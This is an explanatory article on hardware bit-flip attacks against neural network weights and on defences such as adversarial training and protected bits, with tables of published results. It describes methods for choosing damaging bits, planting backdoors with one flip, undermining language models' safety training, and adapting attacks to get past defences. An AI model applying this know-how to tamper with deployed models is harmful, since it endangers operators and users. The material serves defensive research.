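# Defences against hardware tampering with neural network weights: adversarial training, protection of vulnerable bits, and trusted hardware such as Intel SGX

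## How can a few flipped bits change what a neural network does?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives useful outputs. The developer then saves them in a file, and a computer loads them into memory whenever it runs the model on new inputs, a stage called inference. During inference the weights are stored in memory as bits, and anyone who can change those bits can change what the model does without altering its inputs or its training. A bit-flip attack flips a few of these bits, sometimes only one among many millions.

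Researchers have proposed several defences. Developers can train the model on a mix of clean and deliberately harmful data, which is called adversarial training. They can also store the weights so that a flip does less damage, or guard and check the few bits that matter most. Other protections are built into the hardware. Some memory chips correct small errors, and trusted hardware such as Intel SGX, a feature of certain Intel processors, isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. How much these defences help depends first on what a flip does to a stored number.

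### How a computer stores a weight

Developers normally train a network with weights in a floating-point format, the computer's version of scientific notation. Before deployment, many of them convert the weights to small integers, often of 8 bits, which take up less memory and allow faster arithmetic. In the resulting quantized model, each integer is multiplied by a scale to turn it back into a real value. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), a paper on attacking such models, uses one scale per layer, equal to the layer's largest weight divided by 127. If the largest weight is 1.27, the scale is 0.01, and the integer 5 stands for the weight 0.05.

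Signed integers follow a convention with the name two's complement. The lower seven bits count 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit counts minus 128:

weight = scale × (−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀)

The code 00000101 therefore means 4 + 1 = 5, or 0.05 at a scale of 0.01. Flipping the lowest bit gives 00000100, or 0.04, and the model will almost certainly behave as before. Flipping the top bit, called the most significant bit, gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, or −1.23. This bit has the largest place value and also sets the sign, so flipping it turns a small positive weight into a negative one about as large in magnitude as any in the layer. The damage is limited, though, because an 8-bit weight at this scale stays between −1.28 and 1.27 whichever bit flips.

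Floating-point numbers have a far higher ceiling. A 32-bit float consists of a sign bit, eight bits for an exponent and 23 bits for a fraction, and its value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

The weight 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so its stored exponent is 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, and the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹²³, about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Other flips change the weight far less. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.05, and flipping the top bit of the fraction gives roughly 0.034. Each unit of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, so a single weight of 10³⁷ dwarfs the other terms in the sum, and the layers above receive meaningless values.

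Large language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that has the same weak point because it shortens the fraction but keeps the full eight-bit exponent. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, compared the formats and concluded that 8-bit integers typically force an attacker to flip more bits. But quantization rarely covers every parameter. Many models keep small groups, such as biases or normalization weights, as 32-bit floats, which remain as exposed as any other float.

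Experiments confirm the arithmetic. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) found in *Terminal Brain Damage* that corrupting one bit in a full-precision model could considerably lower its accuracy. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) flipped single bits in quantized weights in *DeepHammer* and saw no loss of accuracy in 99% of cases.

### Why bits in memory flip

A computer's main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory recharges every row at short intervals, for example every 64 milliseconds. Rowhammer is a flaw in this design in which repeated access to one row makes the charge in nearby rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next recharge, its bit flips. Researchers have studied the effect since 2014. Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) explain in *FLIPPYRAM* that Rowhammer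 is a security problem because an ordinary program without special privileges can flip bits in memory it has no access to.

Such a program can flip only some bits, because only a small share of cells leak fast enough. At any given time, a weak cell can flip in only one direction, either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, searched two desktop machines and found 22,918 flippable cells, split almost evenly between the two directions, among the hundreds of billions of bits installed. The same cells stayed flippable after a reboot. A stored weight is open to attack only when the bit that matters is in a weak cell that flips in the right direction. An attacker can often arrange this for one bit, but arranging it for many at once is much harder, so researchers usually measure a model's resistance by the flips needed, the number of bit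 flips an attack takes to reach its goal.

Earlier laboratory studies found bit flips in 18% to 100% of the memory modules or computers they tested, mostly in samples of a few dozen. Heckel and colleagues distributed a fully automatic test on USB sticks and online, and volunteers returned results from 822 computers. Bits flipped on 93 of them, or 11.3%. This figure measures what current attack tools can do without expert help. It misses some vulnerable memory, because in half of the test runs without flips the tools had failed at the preliminary step of working out how the machine spreads addresses over its memory chips. It also overstates what an intruder without elevated privileges could do, because most of the tools for DDR4, the previous generation of memory, relied on a system setting that such an intruder would seldom find switched on.

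Newer memory is still vulnerable to bit flips. According to Guo and colleagues, the first published attack on the current generation, DDR5, flipped bits in only one of ten modules, but a later attack named Phoenix produced flips reliably. The Phoenix researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), expect memory already in use to stay vulnerable for many years because nobody can update the chips. Other researchers have flipped bits in the memory of graphics processors, which run many models.

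### How attackers choose bits, and what they want

Flipping random bits does little damage to a quantized model. In 2019 experiments by Rakin and colleagues, 100 random flips reduced an image classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The danger is that an attacker with a copy of the model can find the small number of vulnerable bits, whose flips change the model's output far more than a typical flip does.

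Attackers search for the most damaging bits using the gradient of a loss function. The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training uses the gradient to reduce the loss, but an attacker uses it to rank stored bits by how strongly each would increase it. The gradient for a bit is the gradient for its weight times the scale and the bit's place value, so the top bit of an 8-bit weight scores 128 times as high as the lowest bit. Because the gradient describes small changes and a flip is a large one, attackers measure the real effect of the best candidates on their own copy of the model, keep the flip that raises the loss most, and search again from the altered model.

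Bit flips also interact. Yao and colleagues noticed that extra flips beyond the chosen ones restored some of the lost accuracy, which is why a precise attack does more harm than one that flips more bits. They also found that, for one model, the search could produce many different sets of bits with the same effect, so protecting only one of these sets does not protect the model.

Attackers flip bits with different goals. The crudest attack wrecks the model, so that a classifier does no better than guessing. A second kind makes the model label one class of inputs as another, though it may still handle other inputs correctly. A third plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a hidden trigger, a pattern the attacker prepared, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

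Researchers usually measure redirection and backdoor attacks by the attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. They also need to measure accuracy on all other inputs, because an attack that greatly reduces that accuracy is easy to notice.

### From 13 flips in 2019 to language models in 2026

Rakin and colleagues cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 chosen bits out of some 93 million. They stored the network with 8-bit weights and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where random guessing would also score 0.1%. The result changed engineers' view that neural networks tolerate small errors in their weights, which random faults in quantized models had seemed to confirm. The attackers needed the weights and a sample of a few hundred images, but no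 training data. The number of flips varied with the sample. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten classes, five attempts on an 8-bit ResNet-20 took 7 to 17 flips, and five on a ResNet-32 took 8 to 31.

A year later, DeepHammer applied the idea to physical memory. Yao and colleagues limited the search to bits that could be flipped in the memory they were attacking, then flipped the chosen bits with Rowhammer. Across twelve quantized networks for image and speech recognition, between 2 and 24 flips reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, and the attack took minutes.

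In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) then used bit flips to redirect inputs from one class to another. With about 27 flips, they made an 8-bit ResNet-18 label every test photograph of a hen as a goose, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69% to about 59%. When they did not try to preserve accuracy on the other classes, about 17 flips were enough, but accuracy fell to 32%. This evidence is limited to one pair of classes, three runs, and 25 hen photographs for measuring success, and the average of 27 flips had a standard deviation of almost 17. On CIFAR-10, where the group tested all pairs of classes, redirecting one class often took only one or two flips if they accepted damage to the others.

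Backdoors at first required more flips, from around ten to around a hundred in quantized models. In 2025 Li and colleagues presented OneFlip, which plants a backdoor in a full-precision model with a single flip. Across four image classifiers, one of them a vision transformer, it reached an average attack success rate of 99.6% and reduced accuracy on normal images by an average of 0.06 percentage points. The flip may only double one weight in the last layer, for instance from 0.75 to 1.5, because the trigger drives the input to that weight to an unusually high value. Neither the flip nor the trigger works alone. On CIFAR-10, the trigger without the flip succeeded on 14% of images and the flip without the trigger on 10%, about the rate expected by chance.

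A check for extreme values would miss OneFlip, because a doubled weight lies well within the normal range. Suitable weights are also common. Li and colleagues counted 789 among the 5,120 weights in the last layer of their CIFAR-10 model, and more than 57,000 in the last layer of the vision transformer. A single flip can also plant a backdoor in a quantized model. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, Luo and Zeng, 2025) reports an average attack success rate of 98.9% with one flip in quantized image classifiers, and on average no measurable loss of accuracy on clean images.

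Bit-flip attacks have also succeeded against language models, which many expected to be more resistant because of their size and the redundancy among their billions of weights. Guo and colleagues list earlier work in which three flips made a language model malfunction and, in a later case, one flip crippled Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. Flips can also weaken a language model's safety training, so that it produces content it would otherwise refuse. TFL, an attack by Guo and colleagues, uses fewer than 50 flips to make a model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, such as the wrong name for the first president of the United States, with little or no loss of quality on unrelated questions.

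These attacks all start from a copy of the victim's weights. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to work without one. The attacker takes a public model with the same architecture as the victim, finds the layer and weights most sensitive to disturbance, and records their positions. In language models with 4-bit weights, between 1 and 24 flips at such positions reduced accuracy on multiple-choice tests to about the level of guessing. One flip in Llama 2-7B lowered its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, from 39.5% to 23.5%. The same positions worked on several benchmarks, which supports the claim that an attacker need not know the victim's data. The evidence that the attacker need not know the victim's weights is weaker, because the experiments damaged the public models themselves and included no privately retrained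 copy.

### Who the attacker is

What an attacker knows and where the attacker stands are separate matters, and a defence can hold against one combination and fail against another. Five descriptions cover the cases in the literature, the first two by knowledge and the others by position:

- A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. Most published attacks assume this. It is realistic for the many services that run a publicly available model, and Yao and colleagues add that attackers can sometimes recover private weights from the traces that a computation leaves in shared hardware or in power consumption.
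- An attacker without the weights knows only the architecture, and perhaps owns a public model of the same design. This is the attacker of *Invisible Hands*.
- A tenant on the same machine runs an ordinary program next to the victim's, as a customer of a shared cloud server does. This attacker has no special privileges and depends on a flaw such as Rowhammer. DeepHammer assumes a tenant who also knows the weights, and it assumes an honest, up-to-date operating system.
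- A malicious operator controls that operating system, or the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer among several customers. Such a person may be a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account. The operator can read and overwrite ordinary memory directly and has no need of Rowhammer.
- Someone with physical access can handle the machine itself. Rakin and colleagues mention laser beams as a way to inject faults into memory, and a person with the case open can also tamper with the memory modules or their wiring.

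The tenant's bit flips are also usually temporary, because flips in DRAM disappear when the machine restarts or the program reloads the weights from storage. But Li and colleagues point out that a flip in the last stage of training can end up in the saved file, so that every later copy of the model carries the backdoor.

### Simulated flips and flips on real machines

Many of the numbers in this field come from simulations, in which researchers load a model, flip chosen bits in software and measure the effect. This is a fair test of the model's sensitivity and is easy to repeat on many networks. However, the researchers assume that an attacker can flip every chosen bit. On a real machine, the bits an attacker can flip depend on the memory.

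| Attack | Model and goal | Flips | How the researchers flipped the bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues, 2019 | 8-bit ResNet-18, accuracy down to 0.1% | 13 | In simulation |
| Yao and colleagues, DeepHammer | Twelve quantized networks, accuracy down to guessing | 2 to 24 | With Rowhammer |
| Rakin and colleagues, T-BFA | 8-bit ResNet-18, hens labelled as geese | About 27 | In simulation |
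| Rakin and colleagues, T-BFA | 8-bit VGG-11, one CIFAR-10 class redirected | 2 | With Rowhammer, on DDR3 memory |
| Li and colleagues, OneFlip | Four 32-bit classifiers, hidden trigger | 1 | With Rowhammer, on DDR3 and DDR4 memory |
| Almalky and colleagues, Invisible Hands | 4-bit language models, accuracy down to guessing | 1 to 24 | In simulation |

The introduction to T-BFA attributes the 13-flip result to a real computer system, but the 2019 paper describes simulated flips. T-BFA's own real-machine test was smaller. On a computer with 8 gigabytes of DDR3, an older type of memory, two flips made the classifier VGG-11 assign 98.6% of inputs from one class to another. Accuracy on the remaining classes was 80.6%.

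Real memory hinders these attacks less than one might expect. A model has many damaging sets of bits, so an attacker who cannot flip one bit can look for a substitute, and DeepHammer's bit-flip counts are of the same order as those from simulation. However, these tests used laboratory computers whose weak memory cells the researchers had mapped in advance. The hardware evidence is thinner for language models. *Invisible Hands* reports no physical flips, so its counts measure how fragile the models are, not how often a tenant on a shared server could carry out the attack.

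## How is the strength of a defence measured?

Most researchers measure a defence's strength by running the same attack on a protected and an unprotected model and comparing how many bit flips it takes to make each one fail. A defender also needs to know how well the model works after a smaller attack, how often an attacker can make it give a chosen answer, whether anyone notices the tampering, and what drawbacks the protection has when nobody is attacking. Each has its own measure, and a defence can do well on one and badly on another.

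### Flips needed

The number of bit flips needed to break a model depends on what the researcher counts as failure. On CIFAR-10, Rakin and colleagues flipped bits until accuracy fell below 11%, one percentage point above random guessing, and many later papers adopted that threshold. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, examined how much this threshold affects the result. They trained the image classifiers VGG-11 and ResNet-20 five times each from different random starting weights, then attacked every copy five times. Reducing a VGG-11 to 75% accuracy took 3 or 4 flips on average. Reducing it to 25% took 13 to 20, depending on the copy, and reducing it to 11% took 43 to 113, so most of the flips were made after the model was already useless. Hector and colleagues recommend fixing the number of flips an attacker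 can make, or at least reporting the flips needed to reach several accuracy levels.

The number of flips needed also varies between training runs. The five undefended copies of ResNet-20 needed between 7 and 27 flips on average to reach 11%. This nearly fourfold spread is larger than some published improvements, such as the increase from 20 flips to 42 that *DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports for one training-based defence of ResNet-20.

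Hector and colleagues also found that one earlier paper gave two averages for the same VGG-11, 56.6 and 16.4 bit flips. Their own runs came out close to the higher average. The copy that the earlier researchers had published needed only 10 flips. In each of its layers, one weight was close to 3 and all the others were close to zero. The outlier enlarged the layer's scale, so a flip anywhere in that layer changed a weight by much more than usual.

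Even a careful count of the bit flips needed to break a model is only an upper limit, because a better attack may need fewer. Hector and colleagues built a small network on which the standard search chose bits almost exclusively in the last layer. When they confined the same search to the first layer, it lowered accuracy to 20% with over 50 fewer flips. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) reports an attack that did more damage than the standard one with the same 320 flips. Changing the target can lower the count more than improving the search. The attack in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) alters the program that runs the model rather than the weights. It needed 1.4 flips on average, against 12 to 24 for the attacks on weights in the same comparison.

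The number of bit flips also doesn't show what the attacker had to know. The gradient search of Rakin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a full-precision AlexNet, an older image classifier, by 99.6% with 17 flips. The attack in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reduced it by 98.2% with the same number of flips, but used no data and no such search.

### Accuracy after the attack and attack success rate

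Researchers can instead fix the number of flips and measure the damage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Aegis*, allowed every attack 50 flips. They judged that this would take several hours, because a single flip took tens or even hundreds of seconds on their test machine. Aegis attaches extra classifiers to the inner layers of a network and lets each input exit at one chosen at random. On a VGG16 classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, a backdoor attack with 50 flips succeeded 80.0% of the time without the defence and 20.3% with it. An attack success rate means little without the number of flips, since the rate against Aegis rose to 58.3% with 500 flips.

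The measured strength of a defence also depends on what counts as a successful attack. *DeepNcode* (2024), a defence based on encoding the weights, was tested against attacks that send several classes of images to one wrong label, attacks that redirect a single class, and an attack that misclassifies one particular image. The success rate for a whole class is the share of its images that the model mislabels, while for one image it can only be the share of attempts that work. An 80% rate therefore means that the model mislabels most images of that class in the first case, and that an attacker can usually get the chosen image mislabelled in the second.

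The network's accuracy on other inputs also matters. Wang and colleagues tried confining a backdoor attack to the first three layers of the network. In one test, this raised the attack's success rate against Aegis from 34.5% to 51.7% but reduced accuracy on clean images by 8.9 percentage points.

Tables that compare many defences can mix these measures. The table by Zhou and colleagues lists 1,150 flips both for a network with one-bit weights and for DNN-Defender, which moves important rows of weights around in memory before Rowhammer can flip them. For the one-bit network, 1,150 flips reduced accuracy to 10%. For DNN-Defender, 1,150 is the number of bits the researchers had chosen to protect, and the test stopped there with accuracy still at 91.71%.

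### Detection, false alarms and cost

Researchers report a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for defences that try to detect tampering. DeepDyve, for example, runs a smaller checking model beside the main one and repeats the computation whenever the two disagree. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, tested it with a checker half the size of the main model. With both models intact, DeepDyve raised a false alarm on 9% of inputs. After 20 bit flips in each model, it flagged more than 96% of inputs, but the repeated computation used the same corrupted weights and so did not restore the right answers.

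A detection rate applies only to the kind of tampering tested. A check on the weights cannot detect the attack on compiled models, because that attack leaves the weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues also object that such checks generally need a trusted process to monitor the model continuously, and that detection rates measured in simulation assume this process is in place.

The drawbacks of a defence affect every user, attacked or not. One is a loss of clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary inputs with no bits flipped. Aegis reduced it by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points across eight combinations of model and dataset. The increase in memory depends on the model. On CIFAR-10, Aegis enlarged VGG16 by an eighth, from 58.3 to 65.6 megabytes, but more than tripled the much smaller ResNet32, from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes. It also cut inference time to between 46% and 59% of the original on two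 small devices, because most inputs left the network early.

Hardware defences take up chip area and memory, and comparing them by bytes alone can be misleading. For a computer with 32 gigabytes of DRAM, Zhou and colleagues estimate that Graphene, a Rowhammer defence, needs less than 2 megabytes, while a simple counter for every row needs 32 megabytes in total. However, Graphene needs fast on-chip memory, which costs far more per byte than the DRAM that holds the counters.

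### Random flips and chosen flips

Quantized models usually withstand random errors, but this is weak evidence that they can resist an attacker, who looks for the few bits that do the most damage. Flipping 13 such bits ruined ResNet-18, and 100 random flips have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of including even one of them.

Newer results help explain why random flips do so little damage. Abumandour and colleagues flipped up to 64 random bits across all the parameters of six image and speech classifiers, and the median accuracy of five of them hardly changed. In the six networks, 8-bit weights made up between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits, so nearly every random flip landed where it could do little harm. The exception was a speech classifier that kept 9.7% of its bits in high-precision tensors. In a third of the runs, random flips reduced it to chance accuracy, which here means the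 score from always giving the most common answer. The random test therefore mostly measured how much memory the sensitive parameters occupy.

Random bit flips can serve as a benchmark for a defence. If an attacker who chooses which bits to flip can do no more damage than random flipping, the defence has removed the advantage of choosing. Zhou and colleagues use this standard for DNN-Defender, and they had to protect about 24,000 bits of a VGG-11 before choosing among the remaining bits no longer helped the attacker.

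### Attackers who know the defence

That last test assumed an adaptive attacker, who knew which bits the defence protected and searched for others. When the attacker did not know which bits were protected, DNN-Defender cancelled the chosen flips and the attack achieved nothing. Such a result is little evidence of strength, since attackers can read a published defence. Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard, in which the attacker knows every detail of the model and the defence except the random numbers drawn while the model runs.

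They compared Aegis with an older design whose extra exits are fixed, so each input always leaves the network at the same point. The attack, TA-LBF, tries to make the network misclassify one chosen image. The figures are its success rates against a ResNet32 trained on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 50 bit flips.

| Defence | Attacker who ignores the defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
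| Fixed exits | 3.5% | 99.1% |
| Aegis, random exits | 6.3% | 60.8% |

The original attack changed only the last layer, which most images never reached in either defended network. The adaptive version took all the exits into account. Fixed exits had looked slightly better than Aegis against the original attack, but they gave almost no protection against the adaptive one. Aegis kept part of its advantage, and this was its worst result among the eight combinations of model and dataset, across which the adaptive attack succeeded in 10.2% to 60.8% of cases.

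A defence tested on real hardware also needs to be tested against attacks adapted to it. Wang and colleagues also used Rowhammer to plant a backdoor with ten physical bit flips, and Aegis reduced the backdoor's success rate from 77.8% to 2.0%. But in this test they used the original attack, not one designed to get past Aegis.

Defenders usually write their own adaptive tests, and they may adapt the attack in only one way. *ObfusBFA* (2025) hides vulnerable bits by changing their locations. In its own evaluation, the defence held up well against an adaptive attacker who flips bits across a range around the expected address. Abumandour and colleagues argue that an attacker who targets a whole high-precision tensor, and accepts a flip at any of its bits, would get past it. They did not run that attack against ObfusBFA, but ObfusBFA's evaluation does not rule it out.

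### What a higher flip count buys

If a defence forces every attacker to flip more bits, the gain in security depends on the memory, and Abumandour and colleagues give a formula for estimating it. The attacker first maps m frames of memory to find their flippable cells. Each frame is a 4-kibibyte block that can hold one page of the victim's data. The attack needs to flip r specific bits, each on a different page, and any given cell is flippable with probability p.

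Dividing the frames evenly gives each bit m/r candidate frames. A single frame has no flippable cell at the required position with probability 1 − p, so all the candidates fail with probability (1 − p)^(m/r). At least one works with probability 1 minus that, and because all r bits must flip, the result is raised to the power r:

P(exact) = (1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r

One gibibyte holds 262,144 frames. Abumandour and colleagues base p on an earlier survey of 40 DDR4 memory modules, in which between 0.11 and 2,065 bits per million flipped, with a median of 33. The table shows the formula's results for the median module, the worst one, and a hypothetical module with 0.01 flippable bits per million.

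| Exact bits required | 0.01 per million | 33 per million (median) | 2,065 per million (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0026 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹³ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.00 |

One earlier study needed an average of 28 flips to ruin an undefended ResNet-20. On the median module, an attacker who needs one exact bit is almost certain to get it, one who needs five succeeds more than a third of the time, and one who needs 28 has practically no chance. A defence that raises the number of flips needed from 5 to 28 therefore gives strong protection on the median module, but none on the worst module. The attacker's chances also depend on the amount of memory available. One who could map 16 gibibytes of the median module would get all 28 bits with probability 0.82.

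The formula also assumes that the attacker chooses the bits first and looks for flippable cells afterwards. DeepHammer reverses that order by searching only among flippable bits. Even if only 0.01 cells per million are flippable, one gibibyte contains about 86 of them, and at the median rate it contains about 280,000. A shortage of damaging bits among those cells protects the model from this attacker, but the formula does not measure that shortage. In simulations by Abumandour and colleagues, DeepHammer flipped bits at 0.01 per million but never reduced a model to chance accuracy.

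An attacker who accepts any bit in a large set escapes the formula more completely. If the target pages contain an average of t acceptable bits each, every candidate frame offers t opportunities where it used to offer one, and the probability of landing at least one flip is

P(any) = 1 − (1 − p)^(m × t)

Abumandour and colleagues designed their attack, CoarseHammer, around this difference, targeting the high-precision tensors. At 0.01 flippable bits per million, the formula gives it a probability of at least 0.948 on each of the six classifiers. The lowest value corresponds to about 1,100 acceptable bits per page. One flip may not ruin a model, although in simulation at this rate CoarseHammer reduced some of the classifiers to chance accuracy in up to 84% of runs. Replacing the median module with one that has 3,300 times fewer flippable bits would reduce the chance of getting a single exact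 bit from near certainty to about 1 in 380, but an attacker who can use any of those 1,100 bits would still have a chance of about 95%.

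## Does adversarial training on inputs protect the weights?

Researchers developed adversarial training to defend against attacks that alter a model's inputs but not its weights. It became the usual defence against such attacks, so Rakin and colleagues considered it as a defence against bit flips when they published their own attack in 2019. Later tests suggest that training on altered inputs does not protect the weights and may make them slightly easier to attack.

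### Adversarial examples and the mixed objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer, often with high confidence. In a photograph, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this weakness to the way networks add up their inputs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. Suppose a unit multiplies each number by a weight of size 0.05, and an attacker shifts each number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum rises by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1.5, even though each number has changed by only 1% of its range. To find these directions, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, as in a search for vulnerable bits, but with respect to the pixels instead of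 the weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adding such images to the training data with their correct labels. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = α × (loss on clean inputs) + (1 − α) × (loss on adversarial inputs)

With α = 1, this is ordinary training. Lowering α makes the network more robust to altered inputs but usually reduces its accuracy on clean ones. The network must give the same answer for every slightly altered version of a training image, so it cannot rely on fine details that a small change would destroy. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight.

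Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the same idea as a contest between two searches:

minimize over the weights w: the average of [the largest loss(w, x + δ, y) over all changes δ no larger than ε]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The inner search looks for the change to the input that raises the loss most, and the outer one adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered input. This version sets α = 0, which leaves only the adversarial term. The usual inner search, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps along the gradient and cuts the change back whenever it exceeds ε.

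In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) used the equal weighting to train a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They let each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), change by up to 0.3 in 40 steps of 0.01. The trained network correctly classified 98.4% of clean digits and 91.2% of digits that PGD had altered within the same limit. Adversarial training takes far more computation than ordinary training because each of the 40 steps needs a new gradient.

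### Why it might help, and why a flipped bit is different

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions by class, separated by decision boundaries. Ordinary training can leave a boundary so close to some training images that a tiny change carries them across it. Adversarial training pushes the boundaries away from the images and makes the model's output change more gradually around each one. Changing a weight moves the boundaries instead of the images. If the images are further away, a small movement should leave most of them on the correct side.

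This argument holds to some extent for small changes to the weights. The weight of 0.05 from the earlier example is stored as the integer 5 with a scale of 0.01. If it multiplies a pixel with the value 0.5, flipping its lowest bit changes the weight by 0.01 and the unit's sum by 0.005. Changing the pixel by 0.1, or several pixels by much less each, would have the same effect on that unit.

Flipping the top bit changes the weight by 1.28 and the sum by 0.64. The pixel would have to change by 12.8 to have the same effect, but it can only range from 0 to 1. Rakin and colleagues note in T-BFA that adversarial examples typically change each pixel by less than 6% of its range. A unit in the first layer often takes 27 inputs, from a patch of three by three pixels in three colours. If all its weights had a size of 0.05 and every input moved by 0.06 in the worst direction, the sum would change by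 0.081, about an eighth of the change caused by the single flip.

The flipped weight also affects every image the model processes afterwards, whereas an attacker who alters inputs normally prepares a change for each one. A convolutional layer, the common building block of image classifiers, applies the same weight at every position in the image, so the error appears across the whole picture.

An attacker also has far more weights than input values to choose from. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, almost 90 times the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and Rakin and colleagues cite this difference as one reason adversarial training fails against bit flips. Many of those weights are in later layers, where a flip can directly change the class scores. Training on altered inputs does not limit such changes, because its inner search changes only the input.

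### The test with chosen flips

The journal version of T-BFA (2021) directly tests adversarial training on an 8-bit ResNet-20. Rakin's doctoral thesis, *Exploration of Security and Privacy Challenges through Adversarial Weight Perturbation* (2022), describes the same experiment. The researchers compared an ordinary network with one trained on inputs altered by PGD and with others trained on perturbed weights. They attacked all of them with chosen bit flips and averaged the results over five rounds.

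Training on altered inputs made the network more vulnerable to changes in its weights. Attacks that sent every image to one class or redirected a single class needed fewer bit flips than on the ordinary network. Training on disturbed weights, a different method, raised the number of flips needed by only one or two, and no network withstood eight.

Adversarial training on inputs can have lowered the number of flips needed by only a few, because the ordinary network was already weak. In a separate test in the same paper, an undefended 8-bit ResNet-20 needed an average of 5.2 flips to send every image to one class and 4.4 to redirect a single class. Hector and colleagues, using another attack, found much larger differences between copies of ResNet-20 that differed only in their random starting weights. The claim that the training increased vulnerability is therefore uncertain. The lack of protection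 is better established, because a useful defence would have raised the count well above eight.

An attack that made the network label cats as dogs (class 3 as class 5 in CIFAR-10) while preserving accuracy on the other classes gave a similar result. It reached a 99% success rate with fewer than 25 flips on every version of the network. According to Rakin's thesis, the same attack took an average of 20.8 flips on an undefended ResNet-20, so adversarial training can have added about four at most. Cats and dogs were an unusually hard pair for the attacker, and most other pairs took fewer than ten flips.

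A white-box attacker can get past this defence by running the usual search on the new weights, because adversarial training changes the weights but adds no hidden component or random choice. The experiment is therefore a fair test against an attacker who knows the defence, but it covers only one small network and one pair of classes.

T-BFA cites the 2019 paper as earlier evidence that input training fails, but in that paper Rakin and colleagues applied the two-part loss to the weights instead of the inputs. They combined the loss of the original network with that of a copy that had one bit flipped. That training didn't help either, but the result isn't evidence about training on altered inputs.

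### Tests with random faults

Random faults are a weaker test than chosen flips, but testing with them shows whether adversarial training makes a network more or less sensitive to damaged weights in general. Duddu and Pillai (2019), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, found that networks tolerated faults better after training with random noise on their inputs, gradients or weights, but worse after training for adversarial robustness. They attributed the lower tolerance to overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to its training data.

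Dangarikar and Merkel reached a similar result in 2026. They set randomly chosen weights to zero, 10% at a time, and measured accuracy on clean digits after each step. The adversarially trained network began to fail at lower fault rates than the ordinary one, and the difference became clear once more than 20% of the weights were zero. With 40% at zero, the adversarially trained network averaged 70.4% accuracy, and with 80% at zero its accuracy was close to chance.

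Dangarikar and Merkel's explanation, like the argument for the defence, starts from the network's decision boundaries. Adversarial training places these boundaries well away from the training images, and damaged weights push them back. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that boundaries shaped this way become increasingly fragile as faults accumulate. They say their results are consistent with this hypothesis but do not prove it.

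The evidence has other weaknesses. The 70.4% accuracy is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 31 points, so the result depended heavily on which weights happened to fail. The adversarially trained network also received five more rounds of training than the ordinary one, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the extra training from that of the adversarial images. Zeroing 20% of the weights is also very different damage from flipping five chosen bits, and setting a small weight to zero changes it far less than flipping its top bit would.

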